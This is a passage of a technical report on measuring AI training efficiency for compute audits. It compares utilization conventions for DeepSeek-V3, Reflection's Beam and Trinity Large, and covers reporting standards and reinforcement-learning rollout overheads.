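An engineer may prefer to measure utilization against the speed a chip can sustain within its power limit. DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025), a note on tuning software for running its models, reports that the company's H800s slowed to about 1,600 MHz under load, which lowered the practical 16-bit peak from 990 to about 865 trillion FLOP/s. Against that peak, the causal MFU rises from 39% to 45%. At the 1,352 MHz that Pedersen and colleagues measured on an H100, it would be 53%. Clock speed varies with workload and cooling, so a peak defined this way would differ between clusters, and the developer would supply the number.

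Assuming sparsity lowers the utilization figure instead. A data sheet that includes sparsity lists a peak of about 4,000 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit work, which would put V3's end-to-end utilization at 9%. The 16-bit peak with sparsity and the 8-bit peak without it are both about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, so someone who sees only that number can't tell which peak it is.

The table shows V3's utilization at its reported speed under several of these conventions.

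| FLOP counted per token | 16-bit peak | 16-bit at 1,600 MHz | 8-bit peak | 8-bit peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (short rule) | 35% | 40% | 17% | 9% |
| 250 billion (causal attention) | 39% | 45% | 19% | 10% |
| 280 billion (full attention) | 44% | 50% | 22% | 11% |

The highest figure is nearly six times the lowest, although the chips, the model and the speed are the same throughout. Nobody is likely to confuse the two extremes, but smaller mismatches are more dangerous because the results look reasonable. An auditor might calculate an end-to-end utilization of 35% with the short rule and compare it with DeepSeek's published MFU of 44%. The difference would suggest that 21% of the capacity, about 550,000 chip-hours, had gone to other work. But MFU is also 35% under the short rule, so the gap comes entirely from the mismatched definitions.

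### The dispute over the chip-hours

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, which include the stages after pre-training, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The claim became a public controversy in January 2025, after the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, and that Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, also had doubts. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey alleged that a Chinese hedge fund was pushing the story, partly to hide sanctions evasion. Al Jazeera's *China’s DeepSeek faces questions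 over claims after shaking up global tech* noted that Wang offered no evidence.

To check the declared hours against the training recipe, Epoch AI calculated 3e24 FLOP with the short rule and assumed that the H800s were the slower plug-in cards, with an 8-bit peak of 1.5e15 FLOP/s. This gave an MFU of about 23%, and Epoch AI concluded that the hours were "if anything high" for such a model. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumed that DeepSeek had the faster version of the chip, which DeepSeek's papers later confirmed. With the correct peak, Epoch AI's 23% falls to 17%.

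Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, also found the hours plausible. He used 333 billion FLOP per token, 50% more than the short rule gives, but didn't explain the figure. He used a total capacity of 3.97e18 FLOP/s, close to the 8-bit peak of 2,048 chips. His inputs imply a utilization of about 25%.

These differences didn't affect the verdict, because the question was only whether the declared chip-hours could cover the run, and they could under any of the usual conventions. At full 8-bit speed, 3.3e24 FLOP would take about 460,000 chip-hours, and DeepSeek had declared nearly six times as many.

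Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run had taken so many hours, and attributed this to communication between chips. In most layers, V3 sends each token to eight of 256 specialized experts, which sit on different chips. Epoch AI estimated that if all of this traffic used the slower network between machines, delivering tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone would take 11 days. Returning the results and running the backward pass would multiply that time, possibly past the 55 days that the whole run took. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by sending each token to at most four machines and by computing while the data moved.

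As part of that solution, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to communication, leaving 85% for arithmetic. Zhao, Deng and colleagues' breakdown of a training step also shows 2.1 of 19.9 seconds lost to pipeline idle time. These causes make low utilization credible, but they don't establish how low it had to be, and a better-organized run might have needed fewer hours.

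The check also relied on DeepSeek's reported token count. DeepSeek published the model's weights and configuration, so outsiders could confirm its size, as Epoch AI did for the routed experts, but they could not confirm the number of training tokens this way. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours as it reported, the calculated utilization would have been the same. Epoch AI could say only that 14.8 trillion tokens was in line with other models of that size.

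The check also could not show what DeepSeek's other chips were doing. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They believed that DeepSeek shared these with High-Flyer for trading, research, training and running models. Thompson guessed that Wang's number came from an earlier post by Patel and that Wang had mistaken the whole family of chips for H100s.

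If Patel and colleagues were right, the 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could have supplied 26 million chip-hours during the 54 days of pre-training. V3's declared hours were a tenth of that. DeepSeek had disclosed that its figures excluded earlier research and test runs, so owning more chips would not contradict them. Even if half of V3's declared hours had been slack, that would have been 1.3 million chip-hours, compared with more than 23 million outside the declaration. For this reason, Erben and colleagues treat confirming a declared run and ruling out undeclared ones as separate problems. Agreement between recipe and hardware helps confirm a declared run, and they discuss monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to address undeclared ones.

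### What a reporting standard could settle

A standard could remove most of the spread in V3's utilization figures by fixing the definitions. It could require developers to report the exact chip version, use the 16-bit peak without sparsity, count attention as causal, include downtime in chip-hours, and state the number format each operation used. Developers already have this information, and most of it fits on a page.

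*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) aims more broadly to stop developers from gaming laws that apply above a certain amount of compute or spending. It proposes seven principles. Developers should count all the money and compute they use in developing the final system, but may leave out freely available resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. They may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, and must file an itemized report that others can audit. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

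The first principle conflicts with the definition of useful FLOP. Casper and colleagues want to count all the arithmetic that the chips performed, including recomputation and abandoned branches of training. They criticize an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, for recommending that developers leave these out. Counting it all makes sense for a legal threshold, where a developer has a reason to underreport. In an audit of chip capacity, however, a developer hiding a second job wants the declared one to look as large as possible. It could claim to have recomputed the whole forward pass when it had recomputed almost nothing, and that false claim would account for a quarter of the arithmetic it reported.

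Itemized reports can serve both purposes if they list recomputation separately. The auditor can then add it to the total when checking the threshold and question it when checking capacity, for example by asking the developer to rerun a few training steps with the declared settings. Exempt safety work also needs its own line. Leaving it out of a legal total may be sensible policy, but it still occupies chips, so a capacity audit has to list it.

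Casper and colleagues use V3 as an example of accounting that is too narrow. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from a model in the R1 series, a technique called distillation, but its cost figure excludes the training of that teacher. Casper and colleagues call the hidden costs large, while Epoch AI's estimate for R1 suggests a smaller sum, about $1 million on top of V3's pre-training. Epoch calculated that the main reinforcement learning stage took 6.1e23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's total, though it had to guess the batch size and could be off by a factor of two. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its paper because readers could have used it to work out how many chips the company had. An itemized report would have given readers a figure they could check instead of these guesses.

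An auditor cannot work out from a definition how fast a particular team's software ought to run. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish tolerable margins for estimates, as the EU has done in its reporting rule, but a margin only sets how much error a regulator will accept. Measurements of the same model by other teams would be more informative. *DeepSeek-V3: from roofline to reality* notes that version 6.0 of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, added V3 as a large-scale pre-training task and that NVIDIA submitted a result. Auditors in January 2025 had no such comparison. Even now, a benchmark result from the chipmaker's engineers is better evidence of what the hardware can do than of what DeepSeek's team achieved on slower links.

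## Reflection's Beam: a sparse model below 20 percent utilization

Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Beam is a mixture of experts with 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips, which have more than twice the H100's peak speed. By the measures used so far, most of that capacity did not go to useful arithmetic, and Reflection published enough detail to trace much of the loss.

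### The account of the run

The short rule gives 6 × 2.34e10 × 2.38e13, or 3.3e24 useful FLOP, the same total as for DeepSeek-V3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a 16-bit peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s per chip, so the cluster could have performed 2.6e25 FLOP in 21.9 days. End-to-end utilization was therefore about 13%, compared with 35% for Llama 3.1 405B.

Reflection collected 13.7 trillion unique tokens and repeated many of them, especially code and scientific text, to reach 23.8 trillion. An auditor could easily use the unique count by mistake and calculate 1.9e24 FLOP and a utilization of 7%.

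The parameter count matters less. Adding up the layers shows that the 23.4 billion includes about 0.8 billion input embedding parameters, which Reflection's MFU formula leaves out. Removing these parameters lowers the useful FLOP by 3%. The formula also omits attention, which Reflection puts at about 2% of the total, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

The chip's peak throughput is somewhat uncertain. NVIDIA lists 3.6e17 FLOP/s of 16-bit work with sparsity for a rack of 72 GB300s, which is 2.5e15 per chip without sparsity. Reflection's lower figure, 2.25e15, is for a version it calls the B300 Max-Q. With NVIDIA's figure, end-to-end utilization would be 11.5%. The calculations below use 2.25e15 because all of Reflection's MFU figures do.

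| Stage | Duration | MFU | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, whole run | 21.9 days | 21% steady, 18% average | 77.0% |
| Pre-training, last fifth of the steps | 3.4 days | not given separately | 92.3% |
| Midtraining, texts of 32,000 tokens | 69.0 hours | 13.7% (median) | 81.3% |
| Midtraining, texts of 512,000 tokens | 24.8 hours | 7.7% (median) | 86.1% |

The 18% is an average over all the steps the chips executed, including slow ones after restarts. Multiplying it by the overall goodput of 77.0% gives 13.9%, about one percentage point more than the recipe implies. That difference amounts to 8% of the cluster's capacity, or 250,000 chip-hours.

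The most likely explanation is that Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Reflection subtracts this time from the 21.9 days to get an "effective duration" of 20.2 days. If the 77.0% is a share of those 20.2 days, the expected end-to-end utilization is 18% × 77.0% × 20.2/21.9 = 12.8%, which matches the figure from the recipe. However, according to Reflection's table, the 77.0% covers 21.9 days and includes such events. In that case, the average MFU must have been nearer 17% than 18%, and the difference needs another explanation.

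Reflection reports goodput of 73.2% before its late fixes and 92.3% for the final 20% of steps. The average is 77.0% when weighted by steps, but about 76% when weighted by time, as the definition of goodput requires. Small differences like this are normal in an honest report, but an auditor who wants to account for the last few percent of a cluster needs the underlying log, because the published percentages don't show what happened to 250,000 chip-hours.

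### Midtraining

Midtraining is a shorter period between pre-training and final tuning, in which developers use more specialized data and often longer texts. Reflection midtrained Beam in two stages, the first on 850 billion tokens and the second on 100 billion. Together the stages took about 1.3e23 useful FLOP, 4% of the pre-training total, so their low utilization barely affects the overall account.

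The 7.7% is low partly because this definition of MFU leaves out attention. The omission makes little difference in pre-training, where texts are 16,384 tokens long and tokens attend only to their own document, but it matters much more at 512,000 tokens. Only about one in six of Beam's attention layers attends to the whole text, but if each text were a single document, those layers would do slightly more arithmetic than all the parameter multiplications. Counting that arithmetic would raise MFU to about 17%. Many documents are shorter, so the true figure is between 7.7% and 17%. Padding also lowers the useful share, because Reflection kept documents whole and filled the gaps with empty tokens.

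The midtraining figures also show why an auditor needs a chip count for each stage. The reported tokens, hours, MFU and goodput are consistent with roughly 1,900 chips in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. An auditor who assumed all 6,144 pre-training chips had moved to midtraining would calculate an end-to-end utilization of 3.5% for the first stage. The other 4,000 or so chips were presumably free for different work, which would be legitimate, but an auditor could not detect that work from any efficiency figure for Beam.

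### What an outsider would infer

Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips and the length of the run, but not the recipe, and assumes a utilization of 40%. This is a common assumption, often based on Llama 3.1. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), for example, uses Meta's 38% to 43% as an "empirically-backed efficiency range" for converting FLOP into chip-hours on several kinds of GPU.

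| Assumed end-to-end utilization | Inferred training compute | Multiple of Beam's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% (actual) | 3.3e24 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 5.2e24 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 7.8e24 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1.05e25 | 3.1 |

An outsider who assumes 40% utilization would estimate Beam's pre-training compute at just above 1e25 FLOP, three times what Reflection used. That estimate would also put Beam over the threshold at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Reflection followed pre-training with a large reinforcement learning campaign, which has to be counted separately. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language-model training, and even assuming 20% would overstate Beam's pre-training compute by more than half.

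An auditor who has the recipe but also assumes 40% utilization makes the opposite mistake. At that rate, Beam should have taken 7 days, so the remaining 15 days look like slack. They amount to 68% of the cluster's capacity, or 2.2 million chip-hours, which would be enough to train two more models of Beam's size at 40%. Assuming a rate that suits a dense model on H100s could therefore lead one regulator to think that Beam was over a legal threshold and another to suspect a hidden training run.

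### The slow climb after a restart

Reflection's job recovered from failures 103 times, about once every five hours. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down the job and finding it new machines took 5.5 of those minutes, and starting the trainer took 4.2.

After the first new step, MFU was still below normal and recovered gradually, which Reflection calls the "MFU climb". The median time to reach 90% of the normal rate was 34 minutes, and the median to reach 95% was 50 minutes. In 19 cases the job crashed again before the climb was over. Reflection doesn't count the climb against goodput, because the steps are kept and the time is spent on useful training. The climb shows up instead as the difference between the 21% steady MFU and the 18% average.

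This separation is sensible, but it can mislead an auditor who multiplies the wrong pair of numbers. Multiplying the steady 21% by the 77.0% goodput gives an expected end-to-end utilization of 16%. The actual figure is 12.8%, so about a fifth of the capacity, or 680,000 chip-hours, would seem to be missing.

The reason the climb takes so long is less clear. A restarted job begins with cold caches, and its machines may not all reach full speed at the same time. A few slow machines would be enough to hold back the whole cluster. This explanation is a guess in Beam's case.

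The climb may not explain the whole drop from 21% to 18% either. If MFU rises in a straight line from zero to 90% of normal in 34 minutes, each restart loses about 20 minutes of full-speed training. With three and a half to four hours of productive training between restarts, that loss lowers the average to about 19%. Reflection attributes the full drop to restart warm-up, but some earlier steps may have run below 21% because its engineers were still improving the software.

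Typical restarts explain even less of the goodput loss. Reflection saved a full checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 10 minutes at the steady rate, so a crash would lose 5 minutes of work on average. Adding the 9.7-minute restart and multiplying by 103 gives about one day, but the 23% loss amounts to five days of the run. Subtracting the 1.7 days of other use leaves more than two days that typical restarts can't account for. If the 77.0% already excludes those 1.7 days, the unexplained time is more than three days.

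The difference probably comes from a small number of long outages. Reflection describes several power events that took down the entire fleet, network-card failures that left the job hanging until a timer killed it, and slowdowns in shared storage. A few such events barely change a median. An auditor given only the number of restarts and the median recovery time would expect a goodput of about 95%, far above the actual figure.

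Late in the run, Reflection relaunched the job with fixes including better fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose to 92.3%. The last fifth of the steps took 3.4 days, which implies an end-to-end utilization of about 16%, up from 12% for the rest of the run. The same team, model and chips thus produced two accurate utilization rates, one a third higher than the other. If Reflection had sustained its steady MFU and its late goodput throughout, it would have reached 19% utilization and finished in about 14 days.

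### The 1.7 days of other work

During the 1.7 days when the cluster served other purposes, its peak capacity was about 2e24 FLOP. At Beam's average MFU, that could have yielded 3.7e23 useful FLOP, three times what the first midtraining stage required. Reflection disclosed the diversion, and there is no reason to think it was improper.

The paper could easily have left out the 1.7 days, though. A reader who saw only "21.9 days" and "77.0% goodput" would assume that the missing time had gone to crashes. Hiding 1.7 days among 103 restarts would add only 24 minutes to each, and restarts that long are common on other clusters. The swap would not affect MFU, so even a precise measurement of the training software's speed would not reveal it. Detecting it would require a record of which job had the chips at what time.

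Reflection's racks contained a second pool of capacity outside the account. Each rack holds 72 chips, but the main job used only 64, keeping two of the 18 machines as spares. The spares ran lower-priority work until the main job needed them. Across 96 racks, the spares total 768 chips, with a peak capacity of 3.3e24 FLOP over the 21.9 days, more than the whole cluster had in the 1.7 days of other use. Reflection properly leaves them out of the 6,144 chips it declares for pre-training, since they weren't part of the job. But an auditor who counts racks will find 6,912 chips and an end-to-end utilization of 11%, and will have to determine what the other 768 were doing.

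### Why mixture-of-experts models score low

MFU counts the arithmetic for active parameters, but a cluster has to store, update and move every parameter. Beam has 21 parameters in memory for each one a token uses. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on its training software, attributes most of the difficulties of training sparse models to this mismatch.

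Beam's low utilization starts with memory bandwidth. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, and a forward pass does 2 FLOP with it for each token, so the chip does one FLOP per byte for every token that shares the fetch. A GB300 can read about 8e12 bytes a second, so it needs roughly 280 tokens per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time, a dense layer is well above that threshold. In a layer like Beam's, where each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert gets only 256 tokens, so the chip waits for memory.

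Developers get around this by placing different experts on different chips and pooling the tokens. With 64 chips holding four experts each, every expert receives an average of over 16,000 tokens, drawn from all 64 chips. This makes the multiplications large enough, but the tokens have to be sent between chips.

Beam represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, which takes up about 10 kilobytes. Sending it to eight experts and back in both the forward and backward passes, through 49 mixture-of-experts layers, moves about 16 megabytes. A chip running at peak speed would need 60 microseconds for the token's arithmetic. The links inside a rack could carry the 16 megabytes in about 18 microseconds. The network between racks is 18 times slower and would need 320 microseconds, so the chip would be idle most of the time.

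Reflection kept all expert traffic inside the racks, so this traffic probably isn't the main reason for the low utilization. At 21% MFU, a chip spent nearly 290 microseconds on each token. Even if the software overlapped none of this traffic with computation, sending it at full link speed would take only 6% of that time, though the real share was no doubt higher because exchanges run below full speed. On systems where the fast network connects only eight chips and experts spread across machines, NVIDIA finds that this traffic may take 30% to 50% of a step.

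Other traffic did have to leave the rack, because after each step every copy of the model has to combine its gradients with the others' and collect the updated parameters. If each group of 64 chips held one copy of Beam, each chip would be responsible for 16 gigabytes of 16-bit parameters and would have to send or receive about that much twice per step. Beam's links between racks run at 400 gigabits a second, so this would take 0.6 seconds. The arithmetic for a step of 50 million tokens would take 0.5 seconds at peak speed, so the chips could finish the arithmetic before the exchange was done. A dense model with Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters would need only 0.03 seconds for the exchange.

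Chips have sped up more than their network links. A GB300 does 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so there is less computation time in which to hide communication, and the network has to be faster to compensate. NVIDIA fits its own GB300 systems with 800-gigabit adapters, twice the speed of Beam's links, which would halve the 0.6 seconds.

Beam's actual steps took about 2.4 seconds, long enough in principle for the exchange to happen entirely during computation, but it didn't always. Reflection found that one routine for rescaling values occupied so many of the chip's processing blocks that the communication software couldn't run at the same time. Replacing the routine shortened the step by 10%.

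Much of the step's time is still unexplained, and the likely cause is the large number of small operations. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of running time for Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. A mixture-of-experts model has to choose experts for each token, sort the tokens by expert and put them back in order, which adds about 9% to a layer's time even after tuning. It also needs many more operations for the same amount of arithmetic. The host processor has to launch each one, and a fast chip may finish before the next is ready. NVIDIA reports that on racks like Beam's, this launch delay often becomes the main bottleneck once 8-bit arithmetic has sped up the rest.

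Some overheads are unrelated to the model. Reflection's original method of collecting statistics from 6,000 chips took 15 seconds each time, six times as long as a training step. A new system cut this to about one second every ten steps, which is still 4% of the running time.

Uneven routing and activation recomputation, two common explanations for low MFU, don't fit Beam. Uneven routing can leave some experts overloaded while others are idle, but by the end of pre-training Beam's busiest experts had only 4% more work than average. Reflection also didn't recompute activations in pre-training.

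A controlled experiment gives some idea of how much sparsity alone lowers utilization. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trained small language models on H100s, varying the number of experts. Mean MFU fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. Among runs matched for model size and length of training, those with 32 experts took a median of 1.69 times as many chip-hours as those with one. The models had at most 590 million parameters, and training at Beam's scale brings problems that don't arise in such small runs, but the drop is large given that the chip and the team stayed the same.

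The size of the drop also shows that active parameters are not enough for an audit. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model, Laguna M.1, with 23.4 billion active parameters, the same as Beam, but 225.8 billion in total. The short rule assigns both models the same FLOP per token, but Beam has more than twice as many parameters to store and synchronize, so it could reasonably take more chip-time.

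### Is Beam an outlier?

The best comparison is Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee that uses 13 billion parameters per token. Arcee's announcement, *Trinity Large*, gives 17 trillion training tokens and 33 days of pre-training on 2,048 B300s. That works out to 1.3e24 useful FLOP out of a peak capacity of 1.3e25, an end-to-end utilization of 10%.

| Model | Total ÷ active parameters | Chips | Days | End-to-end utilization |
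|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 2,048 H800s | 54 | 35% |
| Beam | 21 | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 | 13% |
| Trinity Large | 31 | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 10% |

All three figures use the short rule and the 16-bit peak. Including attention could add up to a fifth to Trinity's arithmetic, which would raise its utilization to 12%, still slightly below Beam's. 8-bit arithmetic and a chip-hour count that includes no time for restarts both raise DeepSeek's figure.

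*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems that would have slowed the run. The B300s were new and had recurring faults, which firmware updates later reduced. Some versions of the PyTorch training software didn't fully support the chips, and later versions ran slower on them, so the team searched nightly releases for one that worked well. An upgrade partway through the run made training about 5% faster. These problems are ordinary for new hardware, and they suggest that auditors should expect lower utilization from the first large runs on each new chip.

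The new chips don't fully explain the low utilization. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that the same run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation. If he meant the same number of chips, utilization on H100s would have been 8% to 13%, about the same as on B300s. His estimate was offhand, but it suggests that the model and software were more responsible than the hardware. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a sustained peak MFU of about 31% for a sparse model on A100s, which are two generations older. That figure excludes downtime and the slower parts of the run, so it can't be compared directly with Trinity's 10%.

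A low MFU also doesn't prove that a model is sparse. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of about 20% for a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model and 18.7% for a dense 4-billion-parameter model, both in further training on H100s. Small models, like sparse ones, have small matrix multiplications, which can lower utilization.

So Beam's utilization does not seem unusual for a recent sparse run on its generation of chips, though two runs are limited evidence. But chips of that generation can reach much higher utilization. In a 2026 benchmark on 256 GB300s, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 55% of the 16-bit peak that Reflection used. That figure is inflated because the benchmark used 8-bit arithmetic and its FLOP count includes attention.

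A fairer comparison for Beam is NVIDIA's 16-bit result for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters. On 256 GB200s, the predecessors of the GB300, the model processed 5,100 tokens per second per chip. Using the short rule and Reflection's peak, that is an MFU of 30%, compared with Beam's steady 21%. The GB200s were also 2.4 times as fast as H100s on the same model, roughly in line with their higher peak, which is evidence against the idea that newer chips must have lower MFU.

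NVIDIA had advantages that Reflection lacked. Its engineers wrote the software, forced the tokens to spread evenly among experts, and used a cluster one twenty-fourth the size of Reflection's for a model with less than half the parameters. NVIDIA's 30% is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a rate an auditor should expect from a developer. If Reflection had matched that rate and sustained the 92.3% goodput of its final days, Beam would have taken 10 days instead of 21.9. An auditor who can't rule that out has to allow for slack of up to 54%. Using Reflection's own best rates as the limit lowers the slack to 34%, but those rates come from the developer whose declaration the auditor is checking.

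## Reinforcement learning in Beam and Olmo 3

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material, whereas pre-training uses text that exists before the run begins. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and repeats the process with the updated model. Reflection spent about four weeks on this stage for Beam, compared with 21.9 days on pre-training, and used over 4,000 more chips.

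Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training because generating text uses the chips inefficiently and parts of the system wait for one another. It is also less predictable because both problems depend on the tasks as much as on the hardware.

### Why generating tokens uses so little of a chip

During training, a chip can process every token of a text at once because the whole text already exists. During generation, the model must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip can process only one token at a time for a single rollout. It must still read all the active parameters for that token, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. It must also read a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and this cache grows as the rollout gets longer.

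Generating many rollouts together spreads each read of the model's weights over more tokens. But with a model like Beam, a GB300's memory fills up long before it reaches the 280 or so tokens per read needed to keep its arithmetic units busy. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, eight B300 chips running the model in 16-bit numbers can cache 11.7 million tokens, enough for 117 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each. Each token uses 8 of Beam's 256 experts, so the average expert would get fewer than four tokens per read, which limits the expert layers to about 1.3% of peak.

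Shorter texts, more chips per copy of the model and smaller number formats all raise this limit. Reflection tested the finished model on requests with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, at 50 tokens a second for each user. In 16-bit, each chip produced 211 tokens a second. With the experts in 4-bit and half as many chips per copy, each chip produced 1,263. Counting only output tokens, these rates are 0.4% and 2.6% of the 16-bit peak. A developer that generated its rollouts in 4-bit but declared 16-bit might therefore need only a sixth of the chips it claimed.

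Speculative decoding can also create slack. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, without changing the distribution of its output. Reflection's draft model makes Beam generate 1.9 to 3.0 times as fast. If a developer used this method without declaring it, the rollouts would look the same, but about half to two thirds of the generation time would be available for other work.

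### Waiting for the longest rollout

*Laminar* (2025) reports that generation can take up to 83.1% of the time in a reinforcement learning run on reasoning tasks. In the simplest design, called synchronous, the developer waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before updating the model. A few very long rollouts can then hold up the whole cluster.

In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured idle time during rollouts on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, using models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They ran four engines, each a copy of the model generating its own share of the rollouts. On one workload, the median response was 77 tokens long, but the longest 1% exceeded 2,600 tokens. The median request took 5 seconds, while the longest request in one step took 94 seconds. Across their workloads, the engines were idle for 17% to 57% of the rollout time.

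Better scheduling barely helped, because a step can't be shorter than its longest request. Even a dispatcher given every response length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one. Gholipour and colleagues cut rollout time by 24% to 34%, partly by moving requests between engines mid-response and partly by stopping some of the longest ones. But stopping rollouts changes the data the model learns from, so a developer may have good reasons not to do it.

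The idle figures also understate the lost capacity, because they count an engine as busy while it has even one request. *DORA* (2026) distinguishes capacity lost when devices wait for others from capacity lost when they run with most of their slots empty. In Gholipour and colleagues' tests, an engine handling 256 requests at once ran each one half as fast as an engine handling a single request. A full engine therefore produced about 128 times as many tokens per second as one finishing its last rollout. *Seer* (2025) reports that this final phase can take nearly half of the rollout time.

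Adding chips lowers utilization. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, finds that extra GPUs shorten the training phase but do little about long rollouts. In the *TAILROLL* workload with the lowest idle share, four engines were busy for 83% of the rollout time. If the developer doubled the engines for the same work and the longest request took as long as before, they would be busy for about 41% of the time. So a developer with plenty of chips may honestly report half the utilization of one with few, even with the same model, tasks and software.

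### Synchronous and asynchronous designs

In a synchronous design, the generating chips also stop while the trainer computes the update, because they need the new parameters for the next batch. Asynchronous designs avoid this wait. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes one in which the generating chips start the next batch with the old parameters while a separate group of chips trains on the previous batch. However, the model then learns from rollouts produced by an earlier version of itself, which can make training less stable.

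An auditor can't assume that every developer has accepted that tradeoff. *Seer* notes that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training. *RollPacker* (2025) keeps the synchronous design but saves up the prompts that tend to produce long responses and runs them in separate rounds, so that most rounds finish quickly.

*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs on software engineering tasks, using eight NVIDIA B200 chips, four for generation and four for training. With a synchronous design, the training chips waited for 49.5% of each step. An asynchronous design raised their MFU from 24.0% to 45.4% for a model with 27 billion parameters, and from 12.2% to 19.8% for a sparse model with about 3 billion active parameters. The paper's own method starts computing on each rollout as soon as its score arrives, but updates the model only once per batch. It was as fast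 as the asynchronous design without using outdated rollouts. The 27-billion-parameter model reached the same test score in 121 GPU-hours instead of 234.

These MFU figures cover only the training chips. If the generating chips do one forward pass for each token in training, they do a third as much arithmetic as the training chips, so their MFU in the synchronous run was about 8% and the average for all eight chips was about 16%. But the training chips' MFU during updates was about 49%, and a developer is likely to have that kind of figure at hand. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that veRL, a popular training framework, leaves generation out of the MFU it reports. An auditor who expected 49% from the whole cluster would wrongly conclude that two thirds of its capacity was missing.

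Asynchronous designs still leave chips idle. In Gholipour and colleagues' tests, the engines' idle share rose from 17.1% to 26.5% as the maximum allowed age of the data increased to two steps, because the extra rollouts piled up on engines that were already busy. The developer also has to divide the chips correctly between generation and training. With too few generating chips, the trainer runs out of data, and with too many, rollouts accumulate and go out of date until the developer slows generation down. *ReFlow* (2026) attributes much of the remaining idle time to fixed divisions, since response lengths change during a run.

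Tools and graders add further delays. A model working in a terminal has to wait for the result of each command, and its cache usually stays in the chips' memory meanwhile, taking up space that another rollout could use. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a comparison of training methods, measured an average wait of 2.6 seconds per turn, which adds up to more than four minutes over 100 turns. *RollPacker* finds that scoring and related model runs typically take less than 15% of training time in reasoning tasks, which is too little work to fill the gaps that long rollouts leave.

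### Beam: 100 million rollouts on 10,500 chips

Reflection configured its reinforcement learning system with up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generation. Over four weeks, these roughly 10,500 chips amounted to 7.1 million chip-hours, with a peak capacity of about 5.7e25 FLOP. That is more than twice the peak capacity of the pre-training cluster over its run.

The true capacity was probably somewhat lower. Reflection reports that the ratio of generating to training chips varied from 3.9 to 5.4. With at most 1,920 training chips, a ratio of 3.9 allows at most 7,488 generating chips, for a combined total of 9,408. So for part of the campaign, at least 1,000 of the 10,500 chips must have been outside the main job. They may have been idle, under repair or doing other work.

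Reflection chose an asynchronous design for Beam because some rollouts took much longer than others. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours, and a synchronous system would have had to wait for it. Reflection instead let rollouts continue while it updated the model, so a single rollout could contain tokens from several versions of the model. It also set deadlines and discarded the rollouts that missed them. Those rollouts used chip time without contributing to training, so an auditor would need to know how many there were.

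Keeping the two groups of chips in balance took constant adjustment. Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times, and even between changes the median response length varied by up to a third. The team allowed more rollouts at once when the trainer was short of data, and fewer when rollouts went out of date. It also resized the trainer, using five configurations in all. An imbalance wastes more compute when the generating chips are the ones waiting. If they wait for a fifth of the time, the loss is equivalent to more than 1,700 chips, compared with 384 if the training chips wait that long.

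### What a reconciliation of Beam's figures would need

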